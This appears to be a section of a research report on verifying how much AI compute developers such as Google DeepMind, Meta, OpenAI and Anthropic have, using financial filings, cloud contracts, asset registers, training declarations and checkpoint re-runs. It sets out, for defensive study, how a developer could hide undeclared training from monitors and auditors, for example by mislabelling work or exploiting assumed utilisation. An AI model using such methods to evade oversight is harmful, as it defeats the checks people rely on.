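Alphabet's accounts cover the whole group, so even a perfect count of its chips wouldn't show how many Google DeepMind can use. According to Epoch AI, Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 4 million were in use if chips take three months to deploy. The cloud business's share was about half in 2025, and Google expected it to be just over half in 2026.

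The cloud half doesn't belong entirely to outsiders, since it includes Gemini, DeepMind's family of models, when Google sells it to businesses. The other half isn't all DeepMind's either, because Google also runs recommender systems, which choose what to show each user. Counting the work of serving DeepMind's models as part of its compute, and expressing everything as a share of Google's total:

DeepMind's share = 50% + Gemini sold through the cloud business − other internal uses

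Google publishes neither of the last two terms. If they were, to invent figures, 10% and 20%, DeepMind would have 40% of the 4 million, or 1.6 million H100e. If they were 20% and 10%, it would have 2.4 million. Epoch AI guesses that the other internal uses are larger, which would put DeepMind below half. The two cases differ by 800,000 H100e, nine times the size of the largest hidden programme. Alphabet's capital spending would be the same in both, so it couldn't be used to tell which was true.

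Meta's compute is simpler to estimate in one respect, because Meta wasn't renting any out when Rajgopal tried to reconstruct its fleet. It owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, before subtracting any chips not yet installed. Outside estimates for the middle of that year split its compute roughly equally between frontier AI and recommender systems. Meta then made frontier AI a much higher priority, and Epoch AI thinks the split may have shifted considerably. Each shift of ten percentage points would move 230,000 H100e from one use to the other. Since late 2025, Meta has also rented chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. These add to its laboratory's supply but aren't counted among the chips it owns.

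Technical publications offer a few clues about this division. *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) describes a chip that Meta designed mainly to train ranking and recommendation models, so Meta's spending on it probably adds little to frontier AI. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) connects a gigawatt-scale cluster with Meta's Muse models. A verifier could use such posts to assign some hardware to one purpose or the other, but the clues are weaker for ordinary GPUs, which can do either job. Modern recommender systems are also large transformers, the same kind of neural network as a language model.

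This makes "recommender training" a convenient label for a company that wants to hide something. Drawing up one balance for the whole group, including the cloud business, would be safer than accepting the group's own boundary around its laboratory, but a hidden programme would then be a smaller share of the total. A programme that took 2–5% of a fleet like OpenAI's would take only about 1–2% of Google's fleet of 4 million.

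Other companies have the same problem. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which also builds rockets. Microsoft's in-house Maia 200 chips run both OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own. In October 2026, Microsoft began reporting two business segments instead of three, and one of them combines Azure, its cloud business, with Microsoft 365 and server licences. It also published Azure's revenue in dollars in an earnings statement for the first time, which helps with checking sales but doesn't show who used the chips.

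Independent AI companies can report their compute spending much more clearly. The share-listing documents of MiniMax and Z.ai separate research compute from inference. Epoch AI found from them that inference cost MiniMax $38 million in the first three quarters of 2025, about a fifth of its compute spending, and cost Z.ai $9 million in half a year, about a twentieth. Anthropic had no such filing for 2025, so Epoch AI had to rely on press reports of Anthropic's spending. Alphabet and Meta face no technical barrier to publishing the same split for their laboratories.

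### What the fixed-asset register would settle

Companies keep a *fixed-asset register*, an internal list of the equipment they own, to calculate depreciation. A typical entry gives an asset's description, cost, location, useful life and the date it went into service. An auditor with access to the register and the invoices behind it would be able to see how many accelerators of each model the company bought, rather than estimating the number by dividing a large sum by a guessed price.

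The register would also separate GPUs from CPUs and networking equipment, and show which machines were still under construction. Write-downs and changes in useful life would no longer matter, because they affect an entry's value without removing it. Chips with a book value of zero should stay on the list until the company records their disposal, and the auditor could then ask who bought or scrapped them.

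The auditor would have to check how the company fills in the register, because a single entry may cover a whole rack. In that case, the auditor needs the supplier's parts list to count the chips. The auditor should also look in the building for a sample of machines listed in the register, to find entries for chips that have gone, and check a sample of machines in the building against the register, to find chips that the company left out. The register should also match the totals in the audited accounts, which makes it harder for the company to prepare a special version for the verifier.

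The register could establish who owns most of a group's machines, and perhaps which subsidiary holds each one. Chips that the company leases, holds for sale or owns through a joint venture may be in other records, which the auditor would also need. To find out who used a chip on a given day, the auditor would need the job logs or, if another company had rented the machine, the rental contract.

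## Following cloud contracts, credits and equity deals

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so a verifier has to estimate their supply mainly from what they pay cloud companies. In the simplest case, the verifier divides the spending by the price of a chip-hour:

average fleet (H100e) = spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × hours in the period)

OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to media reports that Epoch AI used to check its estimate of the company's fleet. That estimate rises from 386,000 H100e at the start of the year to 1.74 million at the end. If the fleet grew by the same percentage every month, it averaged about 900,000 H100e and supplied 7.9 billion chip-hours at about $2 each. If it grew by the same number of chips every month, it averaged 1.06 million H100e, at about $1.72 per chip-hour. The $2 price matches the one used for Olmo 3's training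 costs, so the spending and power figures seem consistent.

A verifier who knew only the spending would have to guess the price. $16 billion pays for an average fleet of 1.2 million H100e at $1.50 per H100e-hour, but only 0.6 million at $3. That difference of 0.6 million H100e is seven times the size of the largest hidden programme in the 2–5% range.

GPU-hour prices also change. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that they had risen by about 30% that year. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At $2 per H100e-hour, this would pay for an average of 2.9 million H100e over the year, but at $2.60 only 2.2 million. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so moving to them would offset some of the increase.

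Even a single customer may pay very different prices for similar compute. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $9.9 billion in the third. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, quotes the company as saying that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term compute, which costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Suppose, for illustration, that long-term compute costs $2 per H100e-hour, short-term compute costs $4, and all the second-quarter compute was long-term. Chip-hours would then have grown by only about 32%, while the bill grew by 77%. A verifier who applied the $2 price to the whole third-quarter bill would overestimate the fleet by about 570,000 H100e.

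### When payments and chip-hours diverge

Several common arrangements make spending a poor guide to compute even when the price is known:

| Arrangement | What the accounts show | Compute supplied | Document that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved capacity with a minimum payment | At least the minimum, however little the developer uses | Every hour the cloud company held chips ready | Invoice that lists shortfall payments separately |
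| Cloud credits | Little or no cash leaving the developer | The hours bought with credits | Usage statement before credits and discounts |
| Investment spent on the investor's cloud | Money in for shares, money out for compute | Only what the outgoing money bought | Cloud invoices |
| Shares or warrants in exchange for compute | Unusually low rent | The full amount in the contract | The contract's capacity schedule |
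| Supplier loan or guarantee | A debt, or a possible future liability | None until the chips arrive | Lease and signed delivery records |
| Revenue share | Income from a partner, with no matching cloud bill | Hours the partner ran on its own machines | The partner's usage records for each model |
| Subletting | Revenue at two or more companies for the same chip | Each hour once | The lease and every sublease |
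| Many suppliers | Payments scattered over many ledgers | The sum of all of them | The developer's full payment ledger, checked against suppliers' records |

Most of these occur in Anthropic's finances, which became much easier to study when it filed to go public in October 2026. OpenAI has made no such filing. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts.

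### Anthropic's commitments

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ, and they don't cover the same contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $542–567 billion, based on the first version of the prospectus. An amended version a week later gave $895.4 billion, and *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports another increase eight days after that. The first total includes $125–150 billion for additional TPU capacity from 2028, which the $895.4 billion total excludes.

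These totals are a poor guide to the present fleet, because Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and some of the obligations run to 2045. The $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026 is more relevant. At $2–3 per H100e-hour, it would pay for 2.7–4 million H100e for those 12 months, but this is an upper estimate because some of the money may be for other things.

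Part of the total is minimum payments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) lists at least $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by mid-2033. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, and if it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference.

Whether that difference bought any compute depends on what the cloud company did with the chips. If it kept them available for Anthropic, their hours belong in supply even if they were idle, because Anthropic could have used them. If it rented them to somebody else, the payment bought no compute. In an invented example, a developer falls $1 billion short of its minimum for the year. A verifier who converted the shortfall payment at $2 an hour would credit the developer with 57,000 H100e that it never had,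 and the balance would show a gap as large as one that a hidden programme could cause.

Late delivery causes a similar error, so a verifier should use delivery records to count rented chips, as with purchased ones. Anthropic can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Microsoft also rents GPUs from other companies, so some of the GPU hours it sells may run on another company's machines. The owner and Microsoft would both report revenue for those hours, so adding their revenue figures would count the hours twice.

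Anthropic's deals with SpaceXAI, which include the Colossus 1 rental, are the least certain of its large commitments. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) values them at up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after early 2027. Spending should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered everything, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. At $2–3 per H100e-hour, that would rent 1.4–2.1 million H100e. If either company cancelled, Anthropic could lose a fleet comparable to the one OpenAI had at the end of 2025, all within one accounting period.

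### Credits, investments and shares

A cloud credit works like a voucher, and it causes the opposite error to a shortfall payment. A developer that used $1 billion of credits at $2 per H100e-hour would get the same 57,000 H100e for a year without paying anything. If the credits expired unused, it would get no compute, but its bank statements would look the same. An auditor needs the credit balance at the start and end of the period, and the hourly rate the cloud company charged against the credits, which may be higher than the developer's cash price.

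For a compute balance, it doesn't matter whether an AI developer's money comes from investors or customers. In spring 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Amazon about $5 billion, and both also sell Anthropic compute. Critics of the AI boom worry about such circular deals because they can make demand look stronger than it is. But if Anthropic spends Amazon's $5 billion on Amazon's cloud, it gets as many chip-hours as if customers had provided the money. The verifier only has to avoid counting both the investment and the cloud bill.

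Some of the financing could help the verifier. Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. Each payment would be dated evidence that a certain amount of capacity was in place. However, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out the capacity units in the published contracts, so the amounts aren't public. It did so under a rule that lets companies withhold private information they consider immaterial. A verifier with legal powers could ask for the full text.

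Companies that buy from each other may also settle only the difference between what they owe. Anthropic owes Amazon $6.2 billion in old interest-free loans, and Zinner explains that Amazon may recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. If two companies did the same with compute bills, bank records would understate how much compute was bought. For example, if a developer owed a cloud company $3 billion for compute, and the cloud company owed the developer $1 billion for sales of the developer's models, one transfer of $2 billion would settle both debts. A verifier who saw only the transfer would miss a third of the chip-hours.

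A supplier might also accept part of its payment in shares or warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and listed among Anthropic's business ties a lessor that holds a warrant worth $1.128 billion. The lessor's filing doesn't name the company that issued the warrant. That sum would rent 64,000 H100e for a year at $2 an hour each, although the lessor may have provided buildings instead of chips.

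The value of such securities is a very bad measure of compute. Amazon valued its convertible notes in Anthropic at $146.2 billion at the end of September 2026, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. The $15.7 billion difference would be enough to rent about 900,000 H100e for a year. An auditor should take the amount of compute from the contract and ignore the value of the securities.

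### The Broadcom chip lease

In its largest disclosed equipment deal, which includes a guarantee, Anthropic has agreed to lease TPU capacity for five years, with rent of $125.2 billion excluding interest. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of the rent, according to Wang, Vinn and Cherney (2026), in *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

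Anthropic can give Broadcom notes (promises to pay later) in place of rent, as Rijo explains, so Broadcom won't hand over any of this money in cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt. If Anthropic used the whole facility, its cash rent would fall to about $83 billion, and a verifier who followed only cash payments would miss a third of the chips.

A verifier who went by total payments could make the opposite mistake and overestimate the number of chips, because some of the money goes to interest. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, put Anthropic's five-year equipment leases with Broadcom at $161 billion. The difference between that and $125.2 billion is probably mostly interest. Converting the larger figure into chips would give a count 29% higher.

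Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new company that will borrow money, buy Broadcom's accelerators and networking equipment, and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees part of the equipment's future value, up to the amount of the debt that has first claim on the equipment. The same chips will count as a sale for Broadcom, an asset for the new company, security for the lenders and a lease for Anthropic, so a verifier who added up these entries would count the chips several times. The correct count for 2026 is zero, because deliveries start in 2027.

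Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that the details of an earlier deal of this type were spread across the filings of four other companies. Instead of piecing such details together, an auditor could ask the chips' owner for its fixed-asset register and Anthropic for its signed delivery records. Public information is little help in counting these chips. Anthropic (2026) gave the size of its expanded partnership with Google and Broadcom as "multiple gigawatts", the prospectus gives the lease in dollars, and the price per pod (a group of linked chips) is redacted in the published contracts.

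The lease also changes where the compute appears in the accounts. Anthropic used to buy mostly cloud services and record the expense as capacity became available, but Strauss and O'Reilly point out that accountants treat the new leases more like equipment purchases. A verifier who still estimated compute by dividing cloud bills by a price could therefore conclude that Anthropic's fleet was shrinking when it was growing.

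### Models that partners run on their own chips

When a cloud company runs a developer's model on its own machines and shares the revenue, the developer earns money from inference that isn't in its compute bill. Epoch AI estimated that such inference adds 25% to OpenAI's compute, with an upper limit of 50%. At the end of 2025, 25% comes to about 436,000 H100e and 50% to about 870,000. Epoch AI expects an increase of roughly 25% for Anthropic too.

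If Microsoft declares the machines it runs, the verifier has to exclude those machines from OpenAI's supply and their work from OpenAI's declared use. Suppose OpenAI declared all customer inference on its models, including the part run on Microsoft's chips, but the verifier counted only the chips OpenAI rents. The declaration would then include 436,000 H100e of real work that used none of OpenAI's supply, enough to cover five of the largest hidden programmes. If the verifier instead counted Microsoft's chips in OpenAI's supply but left out their work, an honest company would appear to have a gap of the same size.

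This problem could arise without dishonesty, because a company reporting how widely people use its models would naturally include all of them. The declaration should state which company's machines ran each part of the inference, and the partner's usage records could confirm it.

Revenue figures can't settle the question. Strauss and O'Reilly report that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but a marketplace sale might use chips that Anthropic pays for or chips that the partner runs for itself. They also criticise Anthropic for not disclosing how much it pays each of the three companies or earns through each. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the prospectus divides compute costs between research and customers, but this division doesn't show which supplier provided the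 compute.

Strauss and O'Reilly add that Anthropic hadn't filed its contracts to buy compute from these cloud companies, although US securities rules require a company to disclose contracts it substantially depends on. It also hadn't said how much of its contracted capacity had been delivered or was in use. A verifier would probably find the delivered and in-use figures more useful than any of the dollar amounts.

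### Matching invoices with payments

Every rented chip-hour should leave records at two companies, because the cloud company bills for it and the developer pays. An auditor who obtains both sets can compare the invoices with the payments, and then the cloud company's usage records with the hours the developer declared. The second comparison is necessary because an invoice for "cloud services" could cover accelerators, storage or ordinary processors.

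In an invented example, an auditor collects these records for a 90-day quarter:

| Cloud company | Hours on its usage records | Hours the developer declared | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 900 million | Checks a sample of invoices |
| B | 400 million | 340 million | Looks for an honest cause, such as a disputed handover date |
| C | 120 million | None | Asks why the developer left it out |
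| D | No records obtained | None, though the developer paid D $80 million | Finds out what D supplied |

The missing hours at B equal about 28,000 H100e running all quarter, and those at C equal about 56,000. Together they come close in size to the largest hidden programme. The developer's own accounts could have led the auditor to D, but finding C might require searching the cloud companies' records, because the developer could have paid for C through another firm to hide it.

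Cape Fear Advisors' comparison is the nearest thing to a public trial of two-sided matching, although it used securities filings and not invoices. It identified 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts:

| Who named the other party | Number of ties |
|---|---|
| Both Anthropic and the partner | 4 |
| Only Anthropic | 8 |
| Only the partner | 4 |
| Neither | 2 |

Akamai is one of the names missing from Anthropic's prospectus, though Anthropic has committed to pay it about $11.6 billion over seven years. At $2 an hour per H100e, the average annual payment would rent 95,000 H100e for a year, slightly more than the largest hidden programme needs. A verifier who relied on Anthropic's filing would have missed the deal, but Akamai had reported it to its own investors. Anthropic also has a deal with CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, which CoreWeave announced in a press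 release but which appears in neither company's filings.

Securities law requires companies to report what matters to their investors, so these gaps are not evidence of concealment. The same contract can matter much more to one company than to another. Akamai named Anthropic in a deal worth 39% of its annual revenue. Google's minimum of $121.3 billion averages $16.5 billion a year, which could rent more than 900,000 H100e at $2 an hour, but that is only about 4% of Alphabet's revenue, and Alphabet's filings refer to the customer as "a private company". A verifier looking for 35,000 H100e can't rely on a threshold that lets Alphabet leave out the name of a customer this large.

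Matching also fails if both companies falsify their records. This would be difficult at a large cloud company, where many employees and outside auditors see the accounts, but some suppliers have a strong financial interest in their customers. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion in September 2026, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it. The parts of a prospectus that identify major shareholders can easily miss such interests because they cover voting shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states on its cover that strategic partners are the main holders of a non-voting class. Electricity records and chip registers are therefore a useful further check, especially where a supplier owns part of the developer.

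### What cloud reporting rules would add

Without reporting rules, the auditor has to know which cloud companies to ask. If every cloud company had to report its large customers' compute, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes, a regulator could add up a developer's compute across all of them and find company C without the developer's help. Such reporting matters more as developers use more suppliers. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to distribute its work across several clouds and four families of chips, so no single supplier would see the whole fleet. That software's logs could be among the best internal records for an auditor to compare with the suppliers' reports.

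A useful report would give the chip model, the hours reserved, the hours used and the price, along with any credits or shortfall payments. If companies reported chip-hours as well as dollars, nobody would have to estimate the number of chips from a guessed price. Strauss and O'Reilly want AI companies to report tokens much as US oil and gas producers have to report their output, average price and cost, using common definitions.

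The report would also have to name the company that ultimately used the chips, since a developer can rent through a subsidiary or a reseller. Chip owners other than cloud companies would have to report too. The new company that will own Anthropic's Broadcom chips is a financing vehicle, and a rule written for cloud providers might not apply to it. Anthropic expects Anthropic Direct, the programme that includes its equipment leases, to account for a growing share of its compute investment, so a rule that left out such owners would cover a smaller share of its chips each year.

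## Converting declared training into chip-hours

Every estimate of supply so far ends in chip-hours, but a developer will normally describe a training run by the size of the model and the amount of data. Two formulas turn a declared pretraining run into chip-hours:

operations (FLOP) ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

In an invented example, a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second, so the run needs 6.7 million H100-hours at 50% utilisation, 8.4 million at 40% and 11.2 million at 30%. A verifier who can inspect the model and the data can check the number of operations fairly well, but utilisation is much harder to check.

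### Counting the operations

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains where the 6 comes from. For each token, the chip does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction. Calculating how to change the parameters takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter, which brings the total to six.

The rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to others in the text. Attention adds 12 × layers × model width × text length to the operations per token. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) includes this term and gets 57.9 billion FLOP per token for a model with 8 billion parameters that reads 8,192 tokens at a time. The simple rule gives 48.2 billion, 17% too low. But in the pretraining run described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), attention made up only about 2% of the operations, because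 the software treated each document separately. The declaration should therefore include the formula as well as the total.

Honest developers also get the formula wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on 288 Nvidia GPUs with a reported utilisation of 54%, when counters on the chips showed 26%. The training software had not accounted correctly for the model's design and overcounted its operations roughly threefold. A verifier who accepted that total would have credited the developer with roughly three times as many chip-hours as the work justified. Calculating the operations from the model's code would be safer.

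The conversion also depends on the number format, because the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second applies to 16-bit numbers and doubles for 8-bit numbers. If the developer in the example trained in 8-bit at 40% utilisation, the run took 4.2 million H100-hours. A verifier who assumed 16-bit training at the same utilisation would estimate 8.4 million. The developer could then use the extra 4.2 million for hidden training, and the smallest hidden stage estimated earlier needs under 3 million. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* notes that 4-bit training can exceed 100% utilisation when measured against a 16-bit peak.

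Many runs mix formats. Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak for these by dividing the total operations by the total time they would take if each format ran at its own peak. An H100 that did half its operations in 8-bit and half in 16-bit would have an effective peak of about 1,320 trillion FLOP per second. This is below the simple average of the two peaks because the 16-bit half takes longer.

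### Model and hardware utilisation

The formula uses *model utilisation*, which counts only the operations the model requires. *Hardware utilisation* counts every operation the chip executes, including any that recalculate intermediate results to save memory. Recalculating all of these results adds about a third to the operations in each training step. In one run that Pedersen and colleagues examined, the software reported 26% utilisation and the chips' counters showed 34%. Including the recalculation raised the software's figure to 33%.

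A verifier has to use the same definition for the operation count and the utilisation. With full recalculation, the run in the example executes 1.6 × 10^25 operations. Using that count with a model utilisation of 40% would give 11.2 million H100-hours instead of the correct 8.4 million.

Many measurements of utilisation are lower than published advice suggests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for over 40%, and Baker and colleagues consider around 50% common in training. But when Nvidia reviewed a group of its own large clusters, training averaged about 20% over two weeks, though utilisation was reported for only about a fifth of the workloads. In a separate sample of 608 jobs, the average was 25%. Beam's pretraining ran at 21% when running smoothly and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. At 18%, the run in the example would take 18.7 million H100-hours.

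Large runs tend to be less efficient because chips spend more time exchanging data and waiting for each other. Training on long texts can also lower utilisation. Beam's utilisation fell to 13.7% in later training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% at 512,000. Part of that fall is probably due to how the report calculates utilisation. It leaves out attention between tokens, which takes a larger share of the work as texts get longer.

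### Three ways to account for the hours

Baker and colleagues propose three methods for comparing declared work with the total:

| Method | What the verifier credits | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed efficiency | Chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × a high model utilisation) | The developer trained about as efficiently as it could have | An inefficient but honest developer can't explain all its hours |
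| Measured power | Hardware operations = declared operations × (hardware utilisation ÷ model utilisation) | The verifier can work out the total operations from power use | The same energy can pay for very different amounts of work |
| Physical signatures | Chip-hours = hours in which the chip's power or data traffic matches a verified workload | Undeclared work produces a different pattern | Undeclared training may look like declared training |

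The simplest method is to assume an efficiency, but the verifier can set it too high or too low. Suppose the verifier assumes 50% utilisation for the run in the example and the developer achieved 30%. The run used 11.2 million H100-hours but the verifier accepts only 6.7 million, so an honest developer has 40% of its training hours unexplained. If the verifier assumes 30% and the developer achieved 50%, the developer has 4.5 million spare hours to use as it likes.

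Assuming a mid-range utilisation doesn't help much, because the tolerance is so small. If declared training takes half of a fleet's hours, a hidden programme that uses 2% of the fleet's hours is equivalent to 4% of the training hours. A verifier who assumed 40% utilisation would miss it if the developer's real utilisation were 41.7%. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best achievable utilisation from similar workloads or a detailed model of the cluster, but they expect that significant error could remain.

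They also suggest helping honest developers reach the assumed efficiency, but think the gains would be limited because so many already reach 50%. Judging by the Nvidia measurements, the gains could be larger. In one robotics project, removing a debugging setting that somebody had left on made training on 256 H100s 2.5 times as efficient. The project had been using 2.5 times as many chip-hours for the same work, for a reason that no verifier's model would have predicted.

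It seems better to credit a high utilisation and let the developer explain the shortfall, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation, while a generous allowance can hide a programme. The chips' counters could support the explanation. Pedersen and colleagues estimate hardware utilisation by multiplying the share of time a chip's matrix units are busy by its clock speed relative to the maximum. If that figure is low, the chip can't also have done a large amount of hidden pretraining. A low figure is weaker evidence against hidden agent training, because generating rollouts leaves the matrix units mostly idle anyway. The operator also controls the software that reads the counters.

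Measuring power avoids having to guess the utilisation, but the verifier then has to know how much energy an operation takes. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* measured this on Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, and found a range from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules. Most of the difference came from the number format, and the values being multiplied accounted for a factor of almost two. A developer could do its declared work cheaply, claim that it was expensive, and spend the difference on something else. The paper's limit on this is:

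most hidden operations = (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Even when the verifier knew the declared number format, the limit on hidden work was 1.16 times the chip's full capacity for the period. The limit can exceed full capacity because the hidden work may use a faster format. This is a theoretical worst case, but in the researchers' tests, hidden work equal to 41% of capacity passed as honest.

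If the verifier re-ran the declared work on its own chips, the limit would fall from 1.16 to 0.34, but only if it could also see the clock speed of the developer's chips, which no method currently allows. Without the clock speed, the limit would stay at about 1. With every restriction the researchers considered, including an assumption about what kind of work a cheater would run, the limit fell to 0.059. A chip running at 40% utilisation would still need about 15% of its hours to do that much work, three times the share taken by the largest programme in the 2–5% range.

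Recalculated operations are another problem for this method. If the verifier makes no allowance for them, a developer that recalculates everything has a quarter of its operations left unexplained, but if the verifier allows for full recalculation, a developer that recalculates nothing is credited with a third more operations than it performed. The method also suits agent training poorly, because memory usually limits a chip's speed during rollouts, and *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) says no simple relationship between utilisation and power should be expected in that case.

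A monitor that matches physical signatures needs recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left a declared workload out of these recordings, the monitor raised an alarm almost the whole time that workload ran, so the omission was obvious. Recording everything in one session also caused false alarms. With a short reference recorded on one day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days.

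In Kimpson's study, once training made up 7% of the recordings the monitor learned from, the monitor flagged none of a separate run that trained the whole model. All declared work in the study was inference or idling, so training got into the recordings only if the operator cheated. Under a rule that permits training tools, the verifier would have to include training in the recordings deliberately, and might then be unable to recognise a forbidden run. More detailed signatures might distinguish one kind of training from another, but the study didn't test this, and it used only a single chip and a very small model.

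Signatures may be most useful for checking the efficiency a verifier has assumed. Baker and colleagues point out that if a developer found a way to train more efficiently than that, the change might show up as an unfamiliar pattern.

### What counts as training

What a developer chooses to include can also make its declared total too small or too large. Casper and colleagues recommend counting all the computing used to develop a model, including synthetic data, fine-tuning, abandoned versions and any larger "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from (*distillation*). They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose reported direct training cost of under $6 million left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a model whose outputs helped train it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had recommended leaving out abandoned versions and recalculated operations. Casper and colleagues consider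 this exclusion a loophole.

These proposals concern legal thresholds, for which a regulator wants to know how much compute contributed to one model. In a balance, the verifier wants to know what the developer's chips did, and the two totals can differ a lot:

| Activity | Total for one model, following Casper and colleagues | Chip-hours in the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data made on the developer's chips | Include | Include |
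| Teacher model trained by the developer | Include for each model it teaches | Include once |
| Output bought from another company's model | Include an estimate | Leave out, because it used the other company's chips |
| Free, open model from another developer | Leave out | Leave out its original training |
| Work done only to reduce risks to society | Leave out | Include on a separate line |
| Abandoned versions | Include | Include, with the records that remain |
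| Recalculated operations | Include | Don't add them again if the hours already cover them |

The exemption for risk reduction makes sense for a threshold because it avoids penalising developers for safety work. But that work still uses chip-hours, and a developer that didn't have to declare them could label a hidden programme as safety research.

An exemption for fine-tuning could be large. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommended that a US reporting rule count fine-tuning only when it used more than 15% of the compute used for the original training, roughly where they found a significant improvement in performance. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, this would exempt up to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning, almost twice what the hypothetical agent-training run described earlier would use.

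European rules create the opposite problem. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the compute total for a distilled or compressed model includes the original model's compute. This stops a developer from avoiding regulation by releasing a smaller copy. But a verifier who added the totals for both models would count the original training twice, and the developer could use the extra chip-hours to hide undeclared work.

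Casper and colleagues would let developers estimate figures they can't measure, but require an itemised report that justifies each estimate and exemption. For reconciliation, each item should also give the chips used, the start and end times, the number format and the number of tokens. Agent training needs separate items for generating rollouts and updating the model, because the two run at very different efficiencies.

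### Re-running samples

Even an itemised declaration might describe training that never took place. The verifier can check by repeating small parts of the declared training. During training, the developer saves checkpoints (copies of the model at intervals) along with the data and code used between them. The verifier then picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end. To protect the developer's secrets, this could be done on a small cluster that both sides have secured.

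In a hypothetical example, a developer saves 10,000 checkpoints and fakes 5% of the intervals between them. If the verifier repeats 60 intervals chosen at random, it has about a 95% chance of picking at least one fake. The check uses 0.6% of the original run's compute, or about 50,000 H100-hours for a run that took 8.4 million.

Random samples would probably miss a record made by joining parts of different training runs, because only the joins would look wrong. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little computation on every interval, such as looking for abrupt changes in the model's parameters. The verifier also has to rule out a record fabricated to end at a model the developer already had. It can require a randomly initialised model and a random data order, and test each checkpoint for memorisation of the most recent training data. Researchers have tested these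 defences only in limited experiments.

A successful repeat shows that the declared training leads to the declared result, but the developer may still have exaggerated the hours. It could declare nearly the same run twice, or submit code with unnecessary calculations that it never performed. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for near-duplicates and inspecting the code, and think the unnecessary calculations would be harder to catch. Timing the repeated intervals on the same type of chip would also help with the efficiency dilemma, because the verifier could use a measured utilisation instead of an assumed one. The repeat would have to use enough chips to reproduce the delays of a large cluster.

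Repeating honestly declared training doesn't always give exactly the same results, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. In some pretraining experiments, these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model generates its own training data. The verifier can't require a random order for data that don't exist when training starts, so it loses one of the best defences against a fabricated training record. Rollouts are also hard to repeat, because a tiny rounding difference can change one token, which may lead the model to take a different action. If the environment includes a live website, the page may also have changed since the original rollout.

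The verifier could instead accept the saved rollouts and repeat only the updates, but that would leave the generation hours unchecked, and generation usually takes most of the chip time in long agent tasks. To make those hours checkable, the developer would need to save the random seeds, a record of which requests the chips processed together, and every response from the environment. Baker and colleagues think inference can feasibly be repeated exactly with such records and integer arithmetic, which avoids most rounding differences. To do this throughout agent training, the developer would have to plan for verification before the run began.

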